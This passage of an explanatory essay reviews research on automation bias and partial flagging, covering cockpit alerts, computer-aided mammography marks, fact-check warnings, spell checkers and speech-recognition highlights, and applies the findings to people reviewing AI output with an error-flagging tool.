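In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, an alert caught 78 per cent of conflicts and sounded falsely for 29 per cent of safe aircraft. In a second experiment, a more sensitive alert caught 91 per cent of conflicts but sounded falsely for 47 per cent of safe aircraft. Pilots with the more sensitive alert complied with it less, but they did better at the tracking task and detected conflicts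 more accurately.

The design of the aids may explain the difference. Wickens and Colcombe made an alert more sensitive, which added false alarms but reduced misses, so pilots had more reason to trust it when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues compared a false-alarm-prone aid with a perfect one. Neither missed anything, so the false alarms brought no benefit. Their aid also gave false alarms in 80 per cent of normal trials, far more often than Wickens and Colcombe's alert. Lowering a flagger's threshold likewise adds false flags but reduces misses, so reviewers might trust the unflagged text more.

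Wickens and Colcombe also tested an alert with a middle level, which warned of a possible conflict instead of a definite one. It had no overall advantage over a simple alert. This result is a reason to be cautious about confidence colours on AI output, although readers have more time to interpret such a signal than pilots, who have only seconds.

### The first failure after a good run

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure of an aid that had been reliable until then. Participants operated a simulated process-control system and diagnosed its faults. The aid gave correct advice for several trials, then unexpectedly gave some participants wrong advice and others none. A control group worked without an aid.

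When the advice was correct, people with the aid made faster and more accurate diagnoses and had a lower workload. When the aid failed, they became slower and less accurate, and their workload rose. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did, while missing advice mainly slowed participants down.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, uses the line "the higher the tree, the harder it falls" to describe how an aid that helps more when it is right also does more harm when it fails.

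A person who expects advice and receives none can notice that it is missing and start working out the answer, and the longer response times suggest that participants did so. In a ten-sentence answer with two highlights, nothing shows that there should be a third, so these results don't establish that missing flags do little harm. Skitka's unannounced events are a closer match, because the screen looked the same whether the aid had missed an event or no event had occurred.

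The finding on wrong advice matters more for flags that come with explanations. A plain highlight shows the reviewer where to look, and a wrong one mostly wastes time. A critic model's comment, such as "the notice period should be one month", also supplies an answer, which the reviewer may adopt without opening the lease. To reduce this kind of error, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues recommend that decision aids indicate when their confidence is lower.

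### Attention as the common cause

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explained both complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. Researchers had mostly treated them as separate problems before then.

A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, so when an aid covers one task, they are tempted to focus on the others. If the aid then misses an event, the person isn't looking at the instrument that shows it and makes an omission error. If the aid gives a wrong directive, the person may act before looking at the evidence against it and make a commission error.

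This explains why complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once, as in the drone experiment. In quiet periods, pilots in all four groups detected every failure, even with the imperfect aids. Detection fell to 42 and 58 per cent only when the pilots were also inspecting targets. Skitka's students had no quiet periods because they had to work a joystick throughout.

A pilot can know that one fire message is not enough reason to shut down an engine and still do so before checking the other indicators. Attention also accounts for this result, which is hard to explain by trust alone.

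One likely reason simple practice does not cure complacency, even in experts, is that skipping a check on an aid that is right 94 times in 100 usually has no consequence, so people have less reason to check next time. The students with the miss-prone aid, by contrast, saw the screen flash red whenever they overlooked a failure. They kept watching, and may have learned to do so from these alerts.

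Lack of attention cannot be the full explanation, since a person may also look at a contradicting gauge and discount it. The final response alone does not show whether the person discounted the gauge or never looked at it. Recording eye movements helps only partly, because someone can look at a reading without taking it in.

### Predictions for flagged text

Suppose the lease reviewer works with a flagger that seldom marks a correct sentence and misses few errors. These experiments suggest that the reviewer will act on its flags quickly and check the unflagged sentences less than they would without it. The reviewer will probably catch more errors in total but fewer of the ones the flagger misses. They should check unflagged sentences even less when forty more answers are waiting, and they may neglect those sentences even if they consider the flagger only moderately reliable.

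A flagger that raises many false alarms should make reviewers slower to act on flags and more likely to dismiss correct ones. It may also lead them to check more of the unflagged text, but the evidence for this is weaker. False alarms kept people looking at the gauges in two experiments, but in the traffic-display study, performance on the other task improved as false alarms increased. Even if reviewers do check more, they may not find more errors, just as the drone pilots did not.

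Simulator experiments cannot establish how large these effects are in reading. A gauge takes seconds to read and, in Skitka's experiment, was never wrong, whereas finding the right clause in a lease may take minutes and some judgment. That extra effort could make neglect worse. On the other hand, a reviewer can reread the text, with no ten-second limit and no joystick to hold steady. The experimenters also chose which events the aids would miss, and Skitka's were easy to notice. A real flagging tool may miss errors that people also find hard to notice.

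The most worrying case may be a flagger with few false alarms and low recall. Dixon's students coped with such an aid because the experimenters had warned them about it and showed them the right answer after every trial. A reviewer usually gets neither. Checking a flag against the lease shows the reviewer whether the flag was right, but they learn about a missed error only if they find it themselves or the tenant complains. A flagger that catches one error in five and never flags correct text could therefore seem reliable, and the reviewer could come to trust the unflagged text as if the flagger missed almost nothing.

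## Computer marks on medical images

Breast screening is the clinical task most like reviewing flagged text. A radiologist or other trained reader examines mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection software analyses the same images and marks spots that may be cancer. The reader must then judge the whole image, including the unmarked parts.

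As with many highlighted texts, the marks cover a small part of the image and most of them are false. An unmarked area looks the same whether it is healthy or contains a tumour the software missed. Unlike Skitka's students, readers have no gauge that is always right. They may not learn about a missed cancer until the woman develops symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for it in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that readers used the software for fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74 per cent of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

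### Cancers the software left unmarked

In a British trial of one such product, ImageChecker, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the marks. On average, the marks did not significantly change how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers performed when it failed to mark a cancer.

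Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on eleven and left nine with no marks at all. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the software's output. They caught just 52 per cent of the cancers, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without it. The second group caught 68 per cent. These are the shares of correct decisions:

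| Type of case | Cases | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The nine unmarked cancers were hard to detect, since even readers without the software missed more than half of them. This is the correlated difficulty described earlier, but it can't explain the gap between 21 and 46 per cent, because both groups saw the same images.

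Six senior readers then reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was. From this review, the researchers judged that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. When those six were excluded, readers caught 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54 per cent without it. That comparison rests on only five cancers, because four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked.

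A more serious weakness is that Alberdi and colleagues added the second group later, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with the software recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly, where a mark ought to help. In most rows, their odds of recalling a woman were roughly half those of the other group, whether or not she had cancer. The gap is widest for the unmarked cancers, which is consistent with readers neglecting unmarked images, but part of it may be because the readers with the software happened to be stricter about recalling anyone.

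The readers with the software also had some reason to find an unmarked case reassuring. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, one or two cancers and between six and eleven healthy cases had no marks, so the chance that an unmarked case was cancer was between one in twelve and one in four. In the new set it was one in three. Nobody told the readers that the software would do so much worse, and some didn't notice. Only ten returned the questionnaire afterwards, but four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful.

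A flagging tool could mislead reviewers in the same way if it were used on a new kind of document. Its recall might fall sharply with no visible change in the highlights, and reviewers would keep trusting the unflagged text as much as the tool's earlier record justified.

### How support can make decisions worse

The 2004 experiment did not show how readers had handled the unmarked cancers. They may have searched the images less thoroughly, or seen something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. In their 2009 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues described several ways an alerting tool can lead people to miss more.

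The simplest explanation is that readers search the image less, which can happen even if they don't trust the tool. Readers like to work out why each mark is there, and dismissing false marks takes time and concentration that they could have spent on the rest of the image. They can also dismiss a correct mark because it is surrounded by obviously false ones, so the software may cause errors even on cancers it has marked.

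Readers can also treat the absence of a mark as evidence that a spot is harmless, which the software's designers did not intend. The marks are meant only to draw attention to a spot. The instructions therefore told readers who had decided to recall a woman not to change their minds after seeing the marks. A reader who does change their mind because a spot is unmarked may dismiss a correct suspicion. In the lease example, a reviewer might wonder about the one-month notice period in sentence six but leave it alone because it has no highlight.

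Less obviously, readers may raise their threshold for suspicion. A reader who would normally recall a woman over a borderline shadow might pass it on the first look, knowing that the marks are still to come. This can be reasonable, because a screening programme can recall only so many women, and if the marks prompt more recalls, readers have to make fewer on their own judgement. But they may go too far and miss cancers they would have caught without the marks.

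The false recalls in the 2004 experiment allow a rough comparison of these explanations. Among healthy cases with no marks, readers recalled 12 per cent without the software and 6 per cent with it. If the groups were otherwise alike and the software only made readers skip some unmarked images, the fall in detection from 54 to 33 per cent would imply a false recall rate of about 7 per cent. If readers had instead examined every image but demanded stronger evidence, the rate would have been about 4 per cent. The observed 6 per cent lies between these, and the sample is too small to rule out either explanation.

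Alberdi and colleagues also found that readers could depend on the software while saying they distrusted it, particularly for cancers that were hard to detect. When an image is ambiguous and readers have no better information, even a doubtful second opinion influences them. Reviewers' stated trust in a flagger may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will use it on the hardest passages.

The software reduced some readers' errors on some cancers but increased errors for other readers or cancers, and an average can hide these differences. The paper's example is a tool that might lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

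### Visual search with and without marks

Real screening sets contain few cancers, and radiologists have little time for experiments. So for *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues taught people with no medical training to recognise cancers that the researchers had pasted into real mammograms. Participants had up to ten seconds to say whether each image contained a cancer. In some experiments, a red box marked a suspected cancer on some of the images.

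In the first experiment with boxes, 24 people looked for one particular cancer. Of the images that contained the cancer, 60 per cent had a box around it, 20 per cent had a box somewhere else and 20 per cent had no box. The cancer appeared in either half of all images or 2 per cent of them, which is closer to real screening. Later experiments used a range of masses, some benign and some cancerous. The table gives the share of cancers that people missed. The last column comes from separate experiments in which no image had a box.

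| What people searched for | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | No box on this image | No boxes in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cancer, rare | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% | 10.2% |
| One cancer, common | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Various masses, rare | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% | 20.0% |
| Various masses, common | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% | 8.5% |

The top row is the clearest evidence of neglect. People used to seeing boxes missed 26 per cent of the few cancers that had no box, compared with 10 per cent for people who never saw boxes. They also spent less time on images with neither a cancer nor a box (0.67 seconds compared with 0.93). Every cancer was easy to recognise once a person looked straight at it, so they had probably stopped searching too soon. Across all images with a cancer, they missed about 11.5 per cent, so the boxes brought no overall gain.

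The third row shows the opposite effect. When people searched for various rare masses, those who saw boxes missed slightly fewer of the unboxed cancers than those who never saw boxes. But they also wrongly reported a mass in 32 per cent of the healthy images without a box, compared with 13 per cent in the experiment without boxes. They were more willing to report a mass in any image, which would hide some neglect of the unboxed cancers. When masses were common, people who saw boxes raised more false alarms and still missed more of the unboxed cancers.

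A misplaced box did more harm than no box when people searched for various masses, but less when they searched for one rare cancer. Perhaps any box made people slow down and look at the image properly, which would matter most in the experiment where they were hurrying through thousands of nearly identical images. For text, this suggests that an answer with no highlights may carry a different risk from one with two highlights on correct sentences.

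Kunar and colleagues cite similar results from Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, whose participants searched for a letter T among Ls and missed uncued targets more often than cued ones. Without a comparison group that saw no cues, that gap can't establish that the cues led participants to neglect uncued targets. The last column of the table gives results for such a group in the mammogram searches, although it consisted of different people.

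*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing people the computer's boxes together with the image and showing them the boxes after they had searched the image. People missed fewer cancers overall when the boxes came second, with no increase in false alarms. When the boxes were optional, people asked for them in only 34 per cent of trials.

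American rules already require radiologists to view the image alone first, but this doesn't guarantee a thorough first look. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether people search less carefully when they know that marks will follow. According to Kunar, participants' eye movements covered less of the image during this first search than when no marks were coming. As with the higher threshold in the 2009 analysis, the software affects the reader before it has shown anything.

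People with no medical training, working under time pressure, may neglect unmarked areas more than radiologists do. But they knew from the start that a cancer could have no box or lie outside it, whereas nobody told the readers in the 2004 experiment how many more cancers the software would miss than before. Knowing about such failures seems to help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that telling people about the software's drawbacks made them rely on it less while preserving its benefits.

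### Records from working clinics

If neglect of unmarked areas were common and severe, clinics that adopted the software should have missed more cancers. A study of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women covered 43 facilities in three parts of the United States, seven of which introduced the software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers caught, rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly did not recall, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth.

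The software's marks seem to have changed which cancers readers found. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. The software was good at marking calcifications, the tiny specks that often accompany the early form, so readers may have paid more attention to what it marked and less to the rest. A change in the mix of cancers among the women could also explain the pattern.

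Lehman and colleagues had more data and newer digital images. They compared 495,818 examinations that radiologists read with the software between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with the software and 87.3 per cent without it, and specificity was 91.6 per cent with it and 91.4 per cent without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

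One result fits neglect better. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without it. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, although the clinics and patients could still differ. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis. These radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without the software, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate, so the six-point gap amounts to about 15 cancers.

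In an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, summarised by NEJM Clinician, sensitivity did not change at the centres that adopted the software, while specificity fell from 91.9 to 91.4 per cent.

These results do not measure neglect directly, because they do not separate the cancers that the software marked from those it missed. If the overall detection rate stays the same, the marks may have had no effect, or a gain on marked cancers may have offset a loss on unmarked ones. Suppose the software marks 80 per cent of cancers and readers catch 85 per cent without it. If marks raised the catch rate to 88 per cent for marked cancers, and neglect lowered it to 73 per cent for unmarked ones, readers would still catch 85 per cent overall. To detect such a loss, a clinic would have to store the marks, find out later which women had cancer, and compare how often readers caught the unmarked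 cancers with how often they caught similar ones without the software.

Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were significantly less likely to judge a visible, non-calcified cancer abnormal if the software had not marked it. But the unmarked cancers may also have been fainter, so this result has the same weakness as the letter search.

Another possible explanation for the lack of benefit is that useful marks were extremely rare. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if the software raised sensitivity by 20 per cent, the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, a radiologist would have to pick out one correct mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Radiologists who learn to dismiss nearly every mark get little from the software, even if they still examine the rest of the image carefully.

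*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British randomised trial of 31,057 women, provides the best evidence in the software's favour. It tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers without it, and Kunar and colleagues report that the detection rates were comparable. Two readers normally find more small cancers than one, so the software seems to have made up for the missing second reader. If the single readers neglected unmarked areas, gains elsewhere offset the loss. However, the trial could not count missed cancers reliably. It also did not test one reader working without the software, which is the comparison that matters most for flagged text.

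All of this software is old, so the overall results are weak evidence of how much a current AI system would help. That would depend heavily on how many false marks the system placed. Software that placed only one or two marks a day, all correct, would be much easier to believe than ImageChecker, which averaged about two marks per case in an earlier evaluation.

Some software comments on the whole image instead of marking spots. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested a message about the possible presence of cancer, shown beside the mammogram, partly because boxes catch the eye and cover some of the tissue. But a reassuring message, or the lack of a warning, applies to the entire image, so a reader who believes it may have little reason to search any of it.

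### Wrong advice compared with a missing mark

Pathologists face a different risk when an AI system gives an answer for every image. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some DNA tests are unreliable when it is too low. Each expert judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

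The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, reducing the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgments with AI, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side in agreement with a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert switched to the right side in agreement with a correct AI estimate, so following the AI did slightly more harm than good at this threshold.

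The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 judgments, including the many in which the AI was right, so experts gave way to wrong advice more than 7 per cent of the time when they received it. But some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often judge the same image differently on a second look. In the British mammography trial, readers changed their recall decision between the two viewings in about 28 per cent of cases. A group that made both sets of estimates without AI would have shown how many switches to expect by chance.

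These were commission errors, which arose differently from a missed cancer in an unmarked part of a mammogram. The experts had already examined the tissue and made an estimate, which they then shifted towards the AI's number. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. An unmarked area has no number to shift towards, but the reader may never examine it, or may dismiss a suspicion because no mark supports it.

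Time pressure also increased the size of these errors but not their number. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the countdown, but their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points with it. If a mark were missing, a hurried reader would be more likely to miss the cancer altogether, as the students who rushed through unboxed images did.

Experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI. This is encouraging for cases where the AI's advice is wrong, because an experienced pathologist has a well-founded estimate to compare with the AI's. Experience may help less when the AI fails to mark something, because readers can use it to correct a judgment only about something they have looked at.

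## Partly marked text: headlines, spelling and translation

Long before anyone put flags on chatbot answers, Facebook attached warnings to some false news stories, and word processors underlined some mistakes but not others. Experiments with headlines mostly measure whether people believe the unmarked items. Experiments with proofreaders and translators measure whether people correct unmarked mistakes, which is closer to the lease reviewer's job.

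### Headlines without a warning

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began putting the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on stories that fact-checkers had judged false. Fact-checkers could check only a small fraction of posts, so most false stories carried no warning. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers would take a missing warning as a sign that a story was true.

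In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans recruited online each rated 24 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. A control group saw no warnings. The other group saw the "Disputed" warning on six of the 12 false headlines. Half of that group saw it on one set of six and half on the other, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same headlines with a warning, without one, and in the control group. Participants rated accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1:

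| Headlines | Control group | Group that saw some warnings |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 0.187 |
| False, no warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, no warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

In the statistical model, a warning lowered a headline's rating by 0.032. A headline without a warning was rated 0.011 higher when other headlines had warnings (95 per cent interval 0.005 to 0.018). Both effects on belief were small, and the rise was about a third as large as the fall. Many participants may not have noticed or understood the warning.

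On balance, the warnings helped in this experiment. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 0.220 to 0.208, and belief in the true ones rose slightly. But half of the false headlines had a warning, which is far more than fact-checkers could manage on Facebook. Based on the averages in the table, warnings would increase overall belief in false headlines if fewer than about one in five had one.

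The second experiment used a warning that was hard to miss, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants were social media users who said they might share political content. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said whether they would consider sharing them. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. These are the shares of headlines that people would consider sharing:

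| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

The stamps reduced sharing of the false headlines they marked by 13.7 percentage points and increased sharing of the unmarked false ones by 6.4 points. Because the stamps covered three quarters of the false headlines, sharing of false headlines still fell overall, from 29.8 to about 21 per cent. On these figures, stamps reduce overall sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about a third of them, which is also the threshold Pennycook and colleagues give. This calculation assumes that the effect on unmarked headlines stays the same however few warnings there are, but they point out that the effect may shrink if people believe most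 headlines go unchecked.

Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect. People who saw them were less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines, including true ones.

Participants only said what they would share, and they saw headlines instead of whole articles. The experiments are still strong evidence that marking some items changes how people treat the unmarked ones. They were large, assigned people to groups at random, and compared responses to the same headlines across groups, so the rise cannot come from the unmarked headlines being more convincing.

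Fact-checkers put warnings only on blatantly false stories. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that this could make slanted accounts of real events, which seldom get a warning, seem more credible. A tool that checks only names and dates might likewise make a bad argument look sound.

### What readers take a missing warning to mean

Pennycook and colleagues explain the effect with a Bayesian model, in which the reader makes a reasonable inference from an ambiguous sign. It is the calculation already given for flags, with recall split into two parts: the chance that anyone checked the headline and the chance that the checker got it right. Suppose that a reader thinks a headline has a probability p of being true, that fact-checkers have looked at a share q of headlines, and that they are wrong about a share e of those. If only false headlines get a label, then

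P(true | no warning) = p(1 − qe) / [p(1 − qe) + (1 − p)(1 − q(1 − e))]

This is higher than p whenever the reader thinks that some headlines have been checked and that fact-checkers are right more often than wrong. The size of the increase depends mostly on q. A reader who gives a headline a 50 per cent chance of being true, and trusts fact-checkers completely, should raise that estimate to 53 per cent if fact-checkers check one headline in ten and to 80 per cent if they check three in four. When true headlines are labelled too, an unlabelled headline is one that nobody has checked, and the reader's estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

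The second experiment matches this example closely. Participants were told that fact-checkers had checked 75 per cent of the headlines. Half of all headlines were true, but in the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80 per cent) were true, so a large increase in confidence was justified. Willingness to share is not a probability, so it can't show whether confidence rose by the right amount, but rises of 4 to 6 percentage points do not look excessive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Engineers Ireland that the inference is "actually perfectly rational".

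The inference can be rational and still do harm, because it is correct for the unstamped headlines as a group but makes readers more willing to share the four false ones among them.

Participants' answers about missing warnings suggest that many of them did reason this way. In the first experiment, 21.5 per cent of those asked thought that fact-checkers had verified the headlines without a warning, and about half thought that nobody had checked them yet. In the second experiment, which used more obvious stamps, 38.3 per cent thought the unstamped headlines had been verified.

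That answer was wrong, because the instructions had said that a headline without a stamp was either true or unchecked. Only 6.3 per cent of participants wrote that it could be either, which the questionnaire did not list as an option. Even in the group that saw "TRUE" stamps, 16 per cent said that unstamped headlines had been verified. Explaining what a missing mark means evidently does not ensure that people remember or apply the explanation.

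### Other warnings and labels on AI content

Not every experiment has found the implied truth effect. Katherine Clayton and colleagues tested "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags on headlines and found no change in belief in the untagged ones. An effect as small as the one in Pennycook's first experiment is easy to miss, so this result doesn't rule it out, but it suggests that the effect is modest when the tags are modest. Clayton's team also tested a general warning about misleading news, not attached to any headline. According to a summary of that work in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), the general warning made people believe true news less. Tags on particular items can therefore raise belief in unmarked items, while a general warning can lower it.

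Labels that identify AI-made content raise a related problem because they describe how the content was made, not whether it is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people consider a text less accurate when it is labeled as AI-written. It also raises the concern that readers may trust unlabeled false content more because they assume a person wrote it.

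Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this concern with images. They showed 24 social media posts, each with a claim and a picture, to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half of the pictures were AI-made, and half of the claims with each kind of picture were false. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-made picture. In the last group, a third of the labels were wrong or missing.

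The groups with labels were better than the control group at rejecting false claims with AI-made pictures. Across the whole experiment, people rejected these claims 84.9 per cent of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1 per cent when it had none. But the groups with labels were worse at rejecting false claims with human-made pictures, and they more often disbelieved true claims with AI-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false, with d′ falling from 0.47 to 0.41, which was only just statistically significant.

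In this experiment, the extra trust in unlabelled posts was unwarranted. A claim was equally likely to be false whether or not its picture was AI-made, so even a correct label didn't indicate whether the claim was true. Pennycook's participants, by contrast, had good reason to trust unmarked headlines more. A tool that flags something other than errors, such as unusual wording or sentences without a citation, could mislead reviewers just as the AI labels misled participants.

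Labels also change how people look at the labelled item. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Participants glanced more often at labelled faces than at unlabelled ones, but each glance was shorter, and total viewing time did not increase. Their brain responses did not differ between real and generated faces, so they had little basis for rejecting a wrong label. A reviewer with the lease open has a better basis for rejecting one, provided they check the lease.

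### Spelling and grammar checkers

For a proofreader, finding the mistake in an unmarked item matters more than whether they believe the item. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues (2005) asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, with the spelling and grammar checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that Word underlined, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it underlined. Word therefore flagged half of the errors (50 per cent recall), and half of its flags were right.

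The researchers divided the students by their verbal scores on university admissions tests. Without the checker, high-scoring students found many more of the five unmarked errors than low-scoring students. With it, high-scoring students left nearly twice as many of those errors uncorrected and did no better than low-scoring students.

The researchers had expected weaker writers to rely most on the checker. Stronger writers lost more from using it, probably because weaker writers would have missed errors such as "role-out" even without the software. The same reasoning applies to flags on AI output. The most capable reviewers catch the largest share of errors unaided, so they need the best flagger to gain anything from it.

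Word's checker helped both groups of students with the errors it marked, and it helped low-scoring students more. But students in both groups also spoiled correct passages because Word had underlined them. Word's marks come with a suggested replacement, as a critic model's comments do.

The San Mateo Daily Journal reported overall error totals for the 33 undergraduates in this research. High-scoring students averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while low-scoring students averaged 12.3 and 17. These totals combine all kinds of error, so they don't measure neglect of unmarked text. The two averages with the checker also exceed the 15 test passages in the letter, so they may include mistakes the students introduced themselves, or come from a longer version of the test.

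The letter was an unusually hard test of the software because the researchers chose as many errors that it missed as errors that it caught, and as many false marks as correct ones. The result for unmarked errors is still useful because both groups of students had the same five to find.

### Underlined words in speech transcripts

Speech recognition software produces errors that are harder to spot than misspellings, because every wrong word is a real word. The software calculates a confidence score for each word, which a designer can use to mark the doubtful ones. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) tested red underlining that became more intense as the score fell.

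Sixteen people each dictated 40 short paragraphs of about 20 words and clicked on the mistakes in the transcripts, which the program then corrected automatically. They had underlining for half of the paragraphs and none for the other half. The software got 8.5 per cent of words wrong. These are the shares of errors that people found:

| Errors | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
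| Low confidence, so underlined when marks were on | 81% | 92% |
| High confidence, so never visibly underlined | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The unflagged catch rate, in the middle row, fell by 11 percentage points. The first column shows that without underlining, people found the two kinds of error equally often, so the errors that the software failed to mark were no harder to see. The correlated difficulty that complicates the mammography results is therefore absent here, and the gap between 92 and 71 per cent seems to come from the marks themselves.

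With only 16 participants, however, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.085), while the gain on underlined errors was clearly significant (p = 0.001). Participants did not use the underlining to save time. They took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with it and 9.0 without, a difference that was not significant.

The three percentages in the second column imply that the underlining covered roughly 60 per cent of the errors. People gained 11 points on those errors and lost 11 on the rest, so the underlining had to cover more than half the errors to help overall. The small overall gain of 3 points is about what we would expect from 60 per cent coverage. Some extra trust in unmarked words was justified, because only 3.4 per cent of them were wrong, less than half the rate in the whole transcript. But people missed more of the errors in those words without saving any time.

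Speech recognition has improved enormously since 2008, but its confidence scores were still a poor guide to its errors in tests published in 2025. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann's *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* tested nine commercial and open systems on recordings with known transcripts. Even at the best threshold for each transcript, the scores caught 36 to 64 per cent of the errors, and only about half of the marked words were wrong. Most words, right or wrong, have high scores, so a low threshold misses most errors and a high one marks many correct words.

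In the second part of the study, 36 native German speakers corrected three three-minute transcripts while the recording played, and could not replay it. Each person had no marks on one transcript, marks on about 4 per cent of the words in another, and marks on 13 to 21 per cent in the third. They removed 47, 48 and 45 per cent of the errors respectively, and the marks made no significant difference.

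Kuhn and colleagues do not report how often people caught the same unmarked errors with and without marks, so their experiment can't show whether neglect of unmarked errors cancelled out a gain from the marks. That would not be surprising, since some of these systems have recall below the 50 per cent break-even point from 2008 and others above it. When the marks were sparse, people were more likely to change a marked error than an unmarked one, so the marks did guide them. With many marks, this difference could have been due to chance, and participants rated the marks as too frequent and mostly wrong. Seven wrote that they had ignored the marks after a while.

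The instructions had warned everyone that unmarked words could be wrong, which may have limited any neglect of those words. The task may have limited it too, because a person who follows a recording word by word has to read the whole transcript at the speaker's pace and cannot jump from one mark to the next.

### Professional translators

Many professional translators now correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch. The software can highlight phrases that may be mistranslated, and the translator also has the original text, as the lease reviewer has the lease. The most detailed study of such highlights, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), involved 42 professionals who translate from English into Italian or Dutch.

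Twenty-four of them, 12 for each language, corrected the same machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Three translators per language worked in each of four conditions:

- no highlights
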